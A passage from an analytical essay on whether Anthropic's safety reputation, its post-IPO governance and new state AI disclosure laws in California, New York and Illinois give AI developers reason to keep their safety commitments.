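Anthropic's stock market filing includes 93 pages of risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 2026). This is not strong evidence of candour, because the law requires companies to disclose material risks when they sell shares. But staying silent can count against a company, as when the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave low grades for information sharing to companies that disclosed little.

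### New shareholders behind the same name

Anthropic raised more than 81 billion dollars in a listing that valued it at 1.5 trillion dollars (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Whether the listing changes the type behind the company's name depends on who controls the company. Anthropic has warned that shareholders may find it difficult to replace its directors, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a trust whose trustees may not directly hold company stock elects most of the board, and that the founders keep a majority of the votes on almost everything else.

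This protects Anthropic's leaders from new shareholders somewhat as independence protects central bankers from politicians. But they had already changed the scaling policy nine months before the listing, under the old ownership, so keeping the same people in charge does not guarantee that their promises will stay the same.

### What reputation has achieved

Anthropic's critics and supporters agree that its safety reputation is valuable. *The MisAnthropic Statement* objects to the company's use of that reputation to attract staff and investors. Using it this way would be pointless if neither group cared about safety. Staff are also best placed to notice a broken promise. Anthropic's policy gives most of them access to unredacted reports on the risks of its models and lets them report breaches anonymously. By contrast, the index's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement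 agreement.

Promises have sometimes changed what companies do. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. For business customers, a safety test can also be a test of quality, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, so a developer that wants to keep those customers has a reason to take the results seriously.

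A safety reputation also helps a company influence new laws, and the company can lose that influence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than a billion dollars in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

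*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to revise the bill within four days of the leak. Public criticism can therefore lead the company to change course quickly, at least when it gives up little by doing so.

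### Why reputation may not be enough

The promise to pause is a harder test, because a company that keeps it could fall behind its competitors. Four leading developers weakened that promise, and Anthropic later held the largest stock market listing ever. Investors may have been indifferent to the change or may have welcomed it. Nobody can observe how much the listing would have raised if Anthropic had kept its old policy.

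Customers who did care had few alternatives. Switching to a rival achieves little unless the rival has kept the promise that the first developer broke. When all developers weaken the same promise, each can also cite the others as its reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive gave such a reason for Anthropic's change, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

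The evidence suggests that reputation encourages developers to publish more, adopt affordable safeguards and hold back products that would disappoint customers. There is much less evidence that it would make a developer give up a lead over competitors for the sake of people who aren't its customers.

### What the new laws reveal

Three American states have passed laws requiring large AI developers to disclose some information that outsiders could not see. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the New York and California rules, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audits under the Illinois law.

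| Law | What it adds |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The fines are small. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars and caps the fine for a first violation at 1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Such a fine will hardly discourage a company that expects to gain billions by breaking a promise. The laws will probably matter more than the fines because they give customers, staff, courts and other governments information to act on.

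SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published framework. The threat of a fine makes a developer's promises more credible, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise less or use vaguer words. The Future of Life Institute found that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but some frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds. Anthropic meets the legal requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a breach of its scaling policy would not necessarily break the law.

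Audits could also make honest disclosure less risky. In the example above, the careful developer looked worse because it reported nine incidents and its rival reported six. An auditor who also tested how well each company detects incidents could estimate that the careful developer had 10 and its rival 20. Anthropic already promises a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. It requires outside review of its risk reports only when they cover highly capable models and leave out important information.
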